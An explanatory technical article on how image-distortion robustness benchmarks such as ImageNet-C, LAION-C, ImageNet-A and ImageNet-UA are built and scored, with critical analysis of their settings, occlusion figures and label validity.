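# Image distortion benchmarks meant to be hard for models and solvable by humans: how they are built and what they show

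## What distortion benchmarks are and why new ones were needed

An image distortion benchmark tests how well computer vision models name the object in a photograph after an algorithm has visibly altered the picture. The alteration may be ordinary, like blur or fog, or strange, like a scattering of stickers. Some benchmarks aim for images that models misidentify but people can still recognise. Such images suggest that the picture still holds enough information to identify the object and that the model fails to use it. Researchers build these benchmarks to find out whether a model recognises objects in general or only in pictures like those in its training data.

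### Image classification and ImageNet

The underlying task is image classification, in which a model receives an image and picks one label from a fixed list. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which it picks the recorded label.

Most of this work uses the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has about 1.28 million training images and a separate validation set of 50,000, on which researchers report their results. Top-1 accuracy on the validation set remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), but it has risen little since 2021. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists the best results as 59.3% in 2012, with the network AlexNet, 88.6% in 2021 and 89.5% in 2023. Its strongest entry for 2025 is 89.3%.

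Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set, they found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. The original label often reflects the search query that retrieved the photograph more than its contents. Any distortion benchmark that reuses these photographs and labels inherits the mistakes, so a model can correctly identify a blurred bridge and still be marked wrong.

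### Changing the images and keeping the labels

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data in a test. Distortion benchmarks create a kind called covariate shift, which changes how often different images appear, $P(X)$, but not which label $Y$ is correct for a given image $X$, $P(Y|X)$. For example, laying a checkerboard of light and dark over a photograph of a dog changes $P(X)$, because pictures like that hardly ever appear in training data. It should not change $P(Y|X)$, because the correct label is still "dog". *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines its benchmark in these terms. The definition excludes shifts of meaning, where the relation between images and labels changes.

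The assumption about $P(Y|X)$ can fail because the algorithm copies the original label onto the distorted image, however severe the distortion. If so little of a dog remains that the image could equally well show a cat, the label is still "dog", but nobody could recover it from the picture, so a wrong answer is not evidence about a model's robustness.

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike anything in the training data in the respect being tested. The same foggy photograph can therefore be OOD for one model but not for another, depending on what each was trained on. This dependence became a problem for ImageNet-C, which was the standard distortion benchmark for years.

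### ImageNet-C and its scoring

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 distortion algorithms to the ImageNet validation images. They called the distortions "corruptions" and grouped them into four families.

| Family | Distortions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
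| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 distortions imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in low light, zoom blur when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and frost when ice crystals form on a lens. Each distortion has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to train on ImageNet or other data but not on the 15 distortions, because they wanted to measure how well models handle distortions they haven't been trained on.

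The scoring takes a little explaining, because people still quote it. Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the top-1 error rate of model $f$ on distortion $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error for that distortion is

$$CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 distortions, usually written as a percentage. The division is there because some distortions are harder than others: fog hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better. A model that made half of AlexNet's errors on every distortion would score 50, whatever its actual error rate. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7.

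A model can lower its mCE either by classifying all images better or by losing less accuracy when images are degraded. To isolate the second ability, Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images. By that measure, models barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on distorted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all images.

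*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the scheme to a newer kind of model, the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. It covers 49 types of distortion and replaces AlexNet as the baseline with the weakest current model on each question set.

### Why ImageNet-C lost force

ImageNet-C worked as an OOD test when models trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but leading vision models now train on far larger collections from the internet. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The web is full of blurred, grainy, foggy and over-compressed pictures. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, an open web collection of similar size, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found matching images in all four families. A high ImageNet-C score therefore doesn't show whether a web-scale model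 has learned to handle unfamiliar distortions, because its training data may have contained these ones.

The problem had already appeared on a smaller scale in models trained only on ImageNet. Li and colleagues cite 2021 work by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, who found that popular training techniques for robustness worked because the altered training images resembled ImageNet-C's distortions.

Meanwhile, scores kept improving. DINOv3, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, learned from images without labels or captions. Siméoni and colleagues froze it, trained a linear classifier on top using ImageNet, and measured an mCE of 19.6. This means it made about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet, while ResNet-50 had made about three quarters as many. Other recent models in the same comparison reached 22.7 and 24.1. Li and colleagues saw a similar flattening across their own collection of models.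 Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% as severity rose, and on a simplified version with 16 classes, the models' scores clustered near the top.

"Saturated" slightly overstates this. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested CLIP on ImageNet without further training and found that frosted-glass blur cut its accuracy from 68.4% to 59.0%. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, lost 4.4 points to defocus blur. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much lower accuracy for plain CLIP, an average of 25.7% across ImageNet-C's 15 distortions. Under Gaussian noise, that paper reports 13.0% for CLIP, while Liu and colleagues report 66.0%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in noise strength and CLIP model size, which is a good reason not to compare such numbers across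 papers.

So ImageNet-C still separates weak models from strong ones. The exposure problem seems to me the more damaging of the two complaints, and it remains even though models can still improve their scores.

Strengthening the old distortions also has limits. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, leaves out ImageNet-C's severity 5 because the distortion often hides the object completely.

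### LAION-C

LAION-C was designed to replace the distortions in earlier benchmarks with ones that web-scale training data should not contain. Fanfei Li, Thomas Klein, Wieland Brendel, Robert Geirhos and Roland Zimmermann, who work at research institutes in Tübingen and at Google DeepMind, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Its six synthetic distortions are mosaics, glitches, vertical lines, geometric shapes, stickers and a luminance checkerboard. The name refers to the LAION web collections, but the photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. The team merged fine-grained ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", and chose 273 photographs by hand for each superclass. Applying all six distortions to each photograph at five severity levels produced 131,040 images.

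### Three meanings of "adversarially designed"

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for quite different ways of making a test hard, and the differences affect what a low score means.

LAION-C is adversarial in that its designers invented distortions they expected models to struggle with. If models rely on texture, for example, a designer can choose a distortion that destroys it. Every model is tested on the same images, so their scores are directly comparable. However, the designers may be wrong about which distortions are hard.

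In adversarial filtration, researchers run a chosen model over a large pool of existing images and keep only those it gets wrong, rather than inventing new distortions. The best-known result is ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes them as reliably making classifiers fail despite looking benign to people. The model used for filtering fails by construction, so its score is uninformative, and models that resemble it are at a disadvantage.

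A designer can also choose only the general type of distortion and have a program search, image by image, for the settings that make a given model fail. ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues, works this way. Each model is therefore scored on distortions tuned against it, which is a harsher test than distortions chosen at random.

None of these is the thing that "adversarial example" most often means, which is a change to the pixels too small for people to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two ideas side by side. For a set of distortions $C$, robustness is an average:

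$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

For small adversarial perturbations it is a minimum over every possible change $\delta$ whose size stays under a budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

An optimised distortion shares the worst-case logic of the second formula, but the change it makes is large and visible.

*Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) reports that standard CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 74.9% to 0% under an attack that changes each colour value by at most 2 out of 255. The same family of models, however, keeps most of its accuracy behind frosted glass, a distortion anyone can see. People don't notice the attack's tiny changes, so there is no need to test whether they can still name the object, but a visible distortion might stop them from recognizing it.

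### Two conditions, both empirical

Designers of a benchmark meant to be hard for models and solvable by humans can't establish either property by looking at a few examples. Evidence that it is hard for models can also become outdated as models improve. ImageNet-C, for example, was hard for ResNet-50 but is much less hard for DINOv3.

The claim about people has more often rested on assumption. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that humans generalise well to new corruptions and gave Instagram filters as an example. They also cited experiments by Dodge and Karam in which people beat neural networks on noisy and blurred images. Those experiments are evidence for noise and blur, but they don't show that people cope with every distortion at every severity. *SwordBench* dropped severity 5, which suggests that the claim fails for the most severe distortions.

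Models do badly both on difficult images and on images too distorted for people to recognize, so a benchmark needs a human score to tell the two apart. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the average participant scored 47.0%, compared with 67.5% for the best model. They had deliberately included images that are hard for people to perceive as well.

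## Designing the distortions

Li and colleagues made these images by running photographs through six distortion programs, which they chose from a larger pool. Each candidate interfered with something a recognition system might depend on, such as texture, colour or edges. In early trials, current models did well on the simpler distortions and very unevenly on the more complex ones. The team then kept distortions that were hard enough for the models and that varied in how hard people would find them.

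Each of the final six distortions had to be rare even in web-scale training data and had to test a kind of feature extraction that matters for recognising objects. These requirements are in tension. Randomly shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would produce an image unlike almost anything online, but no visual system needs to recognise a dog in it. Blur tests something useful, but it is too common online to meet the first requirement.

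Li and colleagues looked at model results before choosing the distortions, which may partly explain why models score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. A designer who drafts twenty strange distortions and keeps the six with the lowest scores will end up with a hard benchmark even if models handle most strange distortions well. Li and colleagues don't list the candidates they rejected, so it's hard to say how large this effect was. It affects comparisons between models less, because they are all tested on the same images.

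### The input and the settings

Every procedure starts from the same kind of input. The team shrinks an ImageNet validation photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 by 224. The distortion program changes this square of 50,176 pixels and returns one of the same size. These settings control the strength:

| Distortion | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
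|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | n | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| Glitched | shift (% of width) | 8 | 32 | 50 | 128 | 200 |
| Glitched | shifted regions | 4 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Glitched | colour offset (pixels) | ±4 | ±8 | ±10 | ±16 | ±20 |
| Vertical Lines | vertical sections | 224 | 178 | 112 | 84 | 60 |
| Vertical Lines | vertical step (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Geometric Shapes | shapes | 150 | 300 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
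| Stickers | patches | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | luminance change | ±50 | ±50–100 | ±100–125 | ±125–150 | ±150–255 |

The team tuned the levels by how well people and one model performed, so the steps between them are uneven, and level 3 of one distortion has no physical relation to level 3 of another.

### Mosaic

Mosaic rebuilds a photograph out of other photographs, which come from the ImageNet validation set. In outline:

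```
input: photograph P, setting n, pool of pictures
for each tile T of P:
    c = average colour of T
    Q = the pool picture whose average colour is closest to c
    put Q in the place of T
output: P
```

The result keeps the rough layout of colours when seen from a distance, but up close its edges and textures belong to unrelated pictures. A model has to put the whole image together and ignore what the individual tiles show. Li and colleagues expected neural networks to be bad at this, citing a 2019 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape.

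The paper is ambiguous about whether n is the number of tiles per side or the size of each tile, but the scores fit tile size much better. The text describes an n × n grid, which would mean 16 large tiles at level 1 and 784 small ones at level 5, so the picture would get clearer as the level rises, but the caption above the values calls them tile sizes. A large vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them together, got 89.0% of the level-1 mosaics right and 14.7% of the level-5 ones. It's hard to see how any model could reach 89% from 16 blocks of colour. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to explain an answer, also called a level-1 mosaic "highly pixelated", which would be an odd description of 16 large photographs.

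So n is almost certainly the side length of a tile in pixels. Level 1 then has 56 tiles along each side of the image, and level 5 has 8, which reduces the image to 64 average colours.

The pool of pictures is also a setting, although the table does not list it. Two laboratories can both report "Mosaic, level 3" for slightly different distortions if their pools differ. *Back to Source* (2026), a paper on adapting models to new conditions while they are in use, describes running the released code at the default levels but with a pool of 5,000 validation images instead of 50,000, to save memory. With a tenth of the pictures to choose from, the best colour match should be about twice as far off on average, because the distance to the nearest neighbour in a three-dimensional colour space grows with the cube root of the factor by which the pool shrinks.

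### Glitched and Vertical Lines

Glitched imitates a damaged digital file. The program picks rectangular regions at random and slides each one left or right. It also shifts the red, green and blue layers apart by a few pixels, which puts coloured fringes around edges, and lays horizontal lines over the picture. These changes break up both the texture and the overall layout of the object. Kaufmann and colleagues had already used a milder glitch in ImageNet-UA.

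The code takes its inspiration from glitch-this, a public program for making such pictures. (That the program exists at all is a hint that some glitched photographs are already online.)

All the Glitched settings follow from a single number $g$, which takes the values 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10: there are $2g$ regions, the colour offset is $2g$ pixels, and the shift is $2g^2$ percent of the image's width. The largest shift is therefore 200%, which is puzzling because it should move a region out of the picture entirely. The percentage may describe the whole range from farthest left to farthest right, in which case no region moves by more than one full width. If it is a distance in one direction, the result depends on whether a region that leaves one side comes back in on the other. Anyone rebuilding the distortion from the paper alone would have to guess, and the guess would matter most at levels 4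 and 5.

Vertical Lines cuts the photograph into vertical sections and divides each section into cells from top to bottom. It redraws each cell as one short line in the cell's average colour, tilted to follow the local edge or contour. This preserves the original colours but removes fine detail and continuous outlines. Li and colleagues chose Vertical Lines and Glitched as the most exotic and globally disruptive changes they could construct. They wanted both distortions to destroy the texture cues on which many models rely.

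At level 1 there are 224 sections and each step is one pixel, so a cell is a single pixel and averaging its colour changes nothing. The large vision transformer still dropped to 79.9%. That drop must come from how the program draws the strokes, which the published settings don't specify.

By level 5 the picture consists of 60 × 28 = 1,680 strokes. A level-3 mosaic has fewer than half as many average colours, 784, yet the same model scored 35.8% on the mosaic and 19.4% on the strokes. The amount of colour information left in a picture is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. What replaces the original texture also matters.

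### Geometric Shapes and Stickers

Geometric Shapes scatters overlapping squares, circles and stars across the photograph. It is meant to test amodal completion, the ability to perceive a partly covered object as a whole, such as a dog behind a fence. Li and colleagues cite research that found this ability in infants. The shapes also change the image's overall mix of colours, which should affect people little because they don't mainly use colour to recognise objects. ImageNet-UA has a similar distortion called Kaleidoscope.

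That means a model can fail either because it can't complete the object from the visible parts or because the new colours interfere with recognition, and a single accuracy figure can't separate the two causes. Most of the six distortions have the same problem. Li and colleagues chose each distortion with particular abilities in mind, but no experiment in the paper confirms that a low score reflects a lack of those abilities. They acknowledge that they have not fully explored why certain models do badly on certain distortions.

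Stickers has the simplest procedure:

```
input: photograph P, number of stickers N, pool of pictures
repeat N times:
    Q = a 16 × 16 pixel patch from the pool
    (x, y) = a random position in P
    paste Q onto P at (x, y)
output: P
```

The patches again come from the ImageNet validation set. Like Mosaic, Stickers tests whether a model can recognise the whole image despite misleading local cues. Unlike mosaic tiles, which roughly match the colour of what they replace, stickers have no relation to what they cover.

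### Luminance Checkerboard

The last distortion leaves everything in place and changes only the light. The program lays a 14 by 14 grid over the image, which makes each cell 16 by 16 pixels, and then brightens and darkens the cells in alternation:

```
input: photograph P, range of luminance changes for the level
for each cell in a 14 × 14 grid over P:
    d = an amount within the range
    if row + column is even: add d to the luminance of the cell
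    otherwise: subtract d from the luminance of the cell
output: P
```

This distortion tests whether a model can adjust to local lighting, as people do when they look at something in patchy sunlight under a tree. It adds a constant to the brightness within each cell. At level 1, grey fur with a brightness of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 becomes 170 in one cell and 70 in the next. The contrasts inside each cell don't change, so the fur keeps its texture and the only new features are the artificial edges between cells.

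At higher levels, pixel values reach the limits of the scale. Adding 150 in the light cells turns everything brighter than 105 white, and subtracting 150 in the dark cells turns everything darker than 150 black. Only the originally darker parts of the light cells and the originally lighter parts of the dark cells keep any detail.

This is apparently enough for some models. One vision transformer pre-trained with OpenAI's CLIP method averaged 98.6% over the five levels, so it must have scored at least 93% at level 5, even if it scored 100% on the other four.

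### How much do the stickers cover?

The number of stickers is an input to the program. The strength of the distortion depends on how much of the picture the stickers cover, and a short calculation gives the amount to expect. Each sticker has 256 pixels and the image has 50,176. Ignoring the borders, one randomly placed sticker therefore covers any given pixel with a probability of 256/50,176, or about 0.5%. The pixel stays visible only if all $N$ stickers miss it, so the expected covered share is

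$$C(N) = 1-\left(1-\frac{256}{50176}\right)^{N}$$

Li and colleagues also published their own figures for how much of the object the stickers hide:

| Level | Stickers | Expected coverage of the image | Reported occlusion of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40.0% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 64.0% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 600 | 95.4% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 99.8% | 91.6% |

The reported coverage figures are far too high at level 1 and too low at level 5. If every sticker has to fit inside the frame, coverage is a little higher near the centre, where objects tend to be, but that raises the calculated level-1 figure only to about 44%. No single sticker size would match the reported figures either, because the stickers would have to be about 23 pixels wide at level 1 and 10 pixels wide at level 5.

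The mismatch is quite regular, though. All five reported values lie within 0.3 percentage points of a straight line:

$$\text{reported occlusion} \approx 48.8 + 0.43\,C$$

with $C$ in percent. That is what one would expect if the program places stickers just as the paper describes and the method of measuring occlusion has an offset. Extended to a photograph with no stickers at all, the line gives a reading of about 49%.

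Geometric Shapes points the same way. Its reported occlusion runs from 61.9% through 72.5%, 85.4% and 90.2% to 93.2%. If the average shape covers 0.23% of the picture, a curve of the same form fits all five values to within 0.1 points:

$$\text{reported occlusion} \approx 98.5 - 51.6\,e^{-0.00228N}$$

With no shapes, this gives about 47%. Dividing by the area of the whole picture instead of the area of the object could produce such a number if objects fill roughly half the frame. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't explain how they measured occlusion, and it doesn't explain why the sticker figures stop at 92%.

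The offset affects how to read the scores. The two distortions hide about the same amount at each level according to the published figures, but in the reconstruction above, Geometric Shapes covers roughly 29%, 50%, 75%, 84% and 90% of the picture, clearly less than Stickers. At level 5, about 5,100 pixels remain visible between the shapes and only about 110 between the stickers.

The best model on LAION-C, a very large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 81.0% on Geometric Shapes and 53.4% on Stickers. Much of the gap may come from how little of the photograph the stickers leave visible, though someone who took the published occlusion at face value would probably blame the stickers' misleading content.

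Averages also hide that two photographs at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the most telling part of a photograph is a bird's head that measures 16 by 16 pixels. The stickers miss it completely in about one image in nine at level 1, and in about one in 85 at level 2.

These are reasons to measure a distortion's strength on the finished images rather than infer it from the settings. For stickers and shapes, this takes almost no extra work. The program that adds them can save a mask of the pixels it overwrites, and anyone with an outline of the object can use the mask to compute how much of the object remains visible in each image.

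### Grids that match a model's patches

Many vision transformers divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which gives a grid of 14 by 14. The Luminance Checkerboard uses the same grid, so each patch is lighter or darker as a whole. This should be easier for these models to compensate for than an edge between light and dark through the middle of a patch. A level-4 mosaic has tiles of 16 pixels, so each patch contains exactly one unrelated picture.

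Vision transformers beat people on the checkerboard. Li and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the models process images in patches, which lets them extract information from light and dark regions separately. If so, part of the models' advantage might be an accident of the design.

The scores give little support to that worry. The three models in the main results with the matching grid averaged 71.4%, 70.2% and 68.2% on the checkerboard. The model that scored 98.6% uses 14-pixel patches, which the boundaries cut through. So does EVA, which enlarges the image first and scored 97.2%. But the models with the matching grid also differ from the higher-scoring models in size and training data, so these scores don't isolate the grid's effect. Testing the same model again with the checkerboard moved 8 pixels in both directions would isolate it.

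Stickers largely avoids the problem because it places its stickers at random. Each sticker is as large as a common patch, but only about one in 220 would line up with the grid.

### Distortions that add objects

Stickers and Mosaic both replace evidence in the image with other evidence. The team had manually removed photographs that showed objects from two of the 16 superclasses, such as a dog with a ball. Stickers then pastes in pieces of up to 1,200 other photographs. In the main text, Li and colleagues say the superclasses cover 285 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the dataset's documentation gives 200. If the program draws evenly from the validation set, between 20 and 28 of every hundred stickers come from a photograph of something that is also a possible answer. Many will show only background, but some will show a recognisable part of a fish or a clock.

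When GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, got a Stickers image wrong, it had typically identified the stickers instead of the picture underneath. It labelled a level-4 mosaic of a fruit as "butterfly" and explained that many of the small images showed butterflies. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same kind of mistake with stickers.

Whether this is a failure of vision depends on how one interprets the question. The prompt asked for the main object, which in the mosaic was a fruit, but a person looking at a wall of butterfly photographs might also reasonably answer "butterflies." The argument for such distortions is that real scenes contain many distractions, and a robust system should be able to tell the subject from the clutter. However, a low score could result from too little of the object being visible or from the model answering a different question, and these problems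 need different remedies.

LAION-C does not include two controls that could separate the effect of hiding image detail from the effect of adding misleading content. For Stickers, the program could paste a flat patch of each sticker's average colour at the same position. This would cover the same area without the misleading content, so the difference in accuracy would measure the effect of the distraction. For Mosaic, the program could fill each tile with its own average colour. This is pixelation, which is already one of ImageNet-C's 15 distortions, so Mosaic amounts to pixelation with distracting pictures in the blocks.

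Plain shapes may not be neutral either. The larger of two BEiT-v2 models, another kind of vision transformer, averaged 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, while the other leading models did much better on the shapes. This result is uncertain because the paper's numbers for these two distortions conflict. The large vision transformer mentioned above averages 64.4% on Geometric Shapes in the main results, but its scores at the individual levels average about 12%. For Stickers, the two figures are 24.6% and about 45%. At least one set of numbers must be wrong, and an independent run on the released images would show which.

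### Labels that stop holding

It is plainly reasonable to keep the original label on an image with 100 stickers. With 1,200 stickers, about 110 of the original 50,176 pixels remain, scattered between pieces of other photographs. Li and colleagues write that the higher levels of the Stickers distortion retain little or no meaningful information about the object.

They also report that certain models still classify some of these images correctly, probably from the bits of background that remain visible. For example, green pixels between the stickers make "bird" more likely than "chair". $P(Y|X)$ is still higher for some labels than for others, but the distorted image doesn't determine a single label. A correct answer is a good guess about the scene, and the model may not have recognised an object. So above-chance accuracy on a distorted image doesn't prove that the image still determines its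 label, as the benchmark requires.

Mosaic also approaches this limit, because 64 colours can fit many different objects. The checkerboard stays well short of it, at least for the best models, which still score 93% or more at level 5, so the pictures must contain nearly everything needed to tell 16 categories apart. A single rule for all six distortions, such as dropping level 5, would therefore discard good checkerboard images and keep doubtful sticker ones, because Stickers already covers 95% of the picture at level 4. *Back to Source* ran its main LAION-C comparisons at level 3, where Stickers leaves about 13% of the photograph visible, and tested ImageNet-C at level 5.

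## Letting models choose or tune the hard images

LAION-C applies the same distortion settings to every photograph, whether or not the result is hard. A designer who wants only hard images can use a model to select them, as in the adversarial filtration that produced ImageNet-A, or to optimise the distortions, as in ImageNet-UA. Both benchmarks are reliably hard, but a test built from one model's failures may not be fair to every model tested.

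### ImageNet-A: keeping a model's mistakes

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted a test that models could not pass with shortcuts, which are cues that let a model give the right answer without recognising the object. For example, cows usually stand on grass, so a network can label most cows correctly by recognising the grass. Removing every photograph that a network labels correctly also removes those it labelled using a shortcut.

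They first picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion between them would be a gross error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle shows more about a network's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided classes that overlap ("bee" and "honeycomb"), classes that often form the backdrop of a picture ("valley") and things that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"). Then they downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, using the labels and tags that users had attached. The original ImageNet test set was too small, since filtering it would have left some classes with no images.

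Two copies of the network ResNet-50 did the filtering. One had extra training on the 200 classes alone. The other kept its ordinary ImageNet training, and the team read only the 200 relevant outputs. In outline:

```
input: tagged photographs for 200 classes
for each photograph P with tag y:
    classify 10 crops of P with the two networks
    if any crop gets the label y: discard P
    if either network gives y more than 15% confidence: discard P
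for each confusion (true class, predicted class):
    keep at most 15 photographs
people select clear, valid, single-class photographs from the rest
```

The ten crops make it less likely that a network fails only because of how the picture is framed. The 15% rule removes near misses. The cap of 15 stops a few very common confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, from filling the dataset. For the last step, graduate students memorised the classes and selected images over several months. The dragonfly class shows how much each stage removes:

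| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| After the cap on confusions | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| After human selection | 80 | 5.5% |

About one photograph in a thousand was kept. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more dragonflies with more time, so the human step rejected far fewer photographs for being bad than the 5.5% selection rate suggests.

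With a cap of 15 photographs per confusion, 1,452 photographs must cover at least 97 different wrong labels, so ResNet-50's mistakes on dragonflies were very scattered. But the cap makes rare confusions as prominent as common ones, so the finished dataset doesn't show how often ResNet-50 makes each kind of mistake.

Filtration concentrates wrong labels, which makes the human step essential. If 1% of the dragonfly tags were wrong, about 814 photographs would be mislabeled. A network that correctly detected no dragonfly in them would be marked wrong, so nearly all of them would pass the filter and make up about 9% of the 8,925 photographs that remained.

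### Other models fail on the same photographs

The finished dataset has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified 2.2% of them correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 also got 2.2%, and the much older AlexNet got 1.8%. Random guessing would give 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues took this as evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses. They hadn't been sure the failures would transfer, because in language tests a strong model's failures often don't transfer to weaker models.

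Training on images repainted in the style of artworks greatly improves robustness to synthetic corruptions, but it added only 0.13 percentage points of accuracy here. The best training technique tested, CutMix, which pastes regions of one training image into another, brought ResNet-50 to 7.3%. Pre-training on about 14 million labelled images gave 11.4%. Changing the network itself produced larger gains. A modified ResNet called Res2Net-152 reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%.

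They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where it still scored below 2%. The images in ImageNet-A have little in common except that ResNet-50 misclassified them, whereas the images in a distortion benchmark share an alteration, such as added stickers, that a network can learn to handle.

### How much of the difficulty is background?

The filter doesn't show why models fail on the images it selects. Xiao Li, Jianmin Li and colleagues (2021) investigated the reasons in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, in cluttered scenes, or in unexpected places, like a stingray on a beach. They also mapped which parts of 100 random photographs most influenced a network's answer. In about 70% of the photographs the network got wrong, those parts did not overlap with the object.

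To test the idea, the team had ten volunteers draw boxes around the objects, then cropped the photographs to the boxes. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. The effect is mostly real, because ResNeXt-50, which was not used to choose the images, improved by nearly as much, from 4.8% to 29.4%. ResNet-50's gain alone would be slightly weaker evidence, because the images were chosen so that it got them all wrong, and almost any change to the input would correct some of its near misses.

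Cropping and resizing also make the object bigger. When Xiao Li and colleagues kept the objects at roughly their original size, ResNet-50 scored 16.9%. They attribute about 17 points to removing the background and the other eight to enlarging the object.

That is a substantial effect, but most of the difficulty remains. Even on the cropped and enlarged images, ResNet-50 is about 65 points below its usual accuracy on these classes. Unusual poses, odd angles and partly hidden objects probably account for much of the remaining gap.

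The volunteers also discarded 127 of the 7,500 photographs (under 2%), which months of careful checking had missed. Some showed objects from several classes, and others were unrecognisable even to someone who knew the label, such as an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance in it.

### Where leading models stand on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best models. In 2021, Xiao Li and colleagues mentioned a large network that had reached 83.7% accuracy using extra images from outside ImageNet. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues reported 86.9% for DINOv3, slightly behind PE, another recent vision model, and ahead of SigLIP 2. The team that built ImageNet-A estimated human accuracy at about 90%, so the best models are now close to human level. Some of the improvement may come from models having seen the test photographs in training, since the photographs were on public websites that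 also supply training data.

*Stranger Things* (2026) suggests that vision models still rely on backgrounds. It tests objects in surroundings where they don't normally appear. A classifier on a smaller DINOv3 model showed a gap of 23.9 points between typical and atypical surroundings. The gap was 21.5 points for DINOv2 and 19.3 for the original DINO, so it grew as the models got better and their training sets larger. A model with a high score on ImageNet-A avoids most of ResNet-50's old mistakes but may still have the weakness that caused them.

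### ImageNet-UA: searching for the worst settings

Filtering can only find failures that already exist in the pool. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues create new failures. Their benchmark took its current form, ImageNet-UA, in a 2023 revision. They had in mind people who alter images on purpose, such as advertisers who change an advert's pixels to get it past an ad blocker trained on last year's adverts.

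A distortion program $A$ takes a photograph $x$ and a set of adjustable values $\delta$, and returns the distorted image. A bound $\varepsilon$ limits how large the values can be:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

With random values of $\delta$, this is an ordinary distortion of the LAION-C kind. To optimise it, the program searches for the values that do the most damage to a particular model $f$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The search looks for

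$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y\big)$$

(The paper prints a minimum here, but with the usual kind of loss it must mean a maximum.) The search has full access to the model's internals, and it works by small steps:

```
input: photograph x, label y, model f, distortion A, bound ε
δ = random values within the bound
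repeat 90 times:
    compute how the loss of f on A(x, δ) changes with each value in δ
    move the values a small step in the direction that raises the loss
    if δ now exceeds the bound: bring it back inside
output: A(x, δ)
```

The 90 steps apply to Glitch and Kaleidoscope, the two distortions that have counterparts in LAION-C. Glitch turns the image grey, splits it into horizontal bars, and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar. Kaleidoscope lays randomly coloured polygons over the picture. The search then tunes the colour inside each polygon and the brightness of the pixels along its border.

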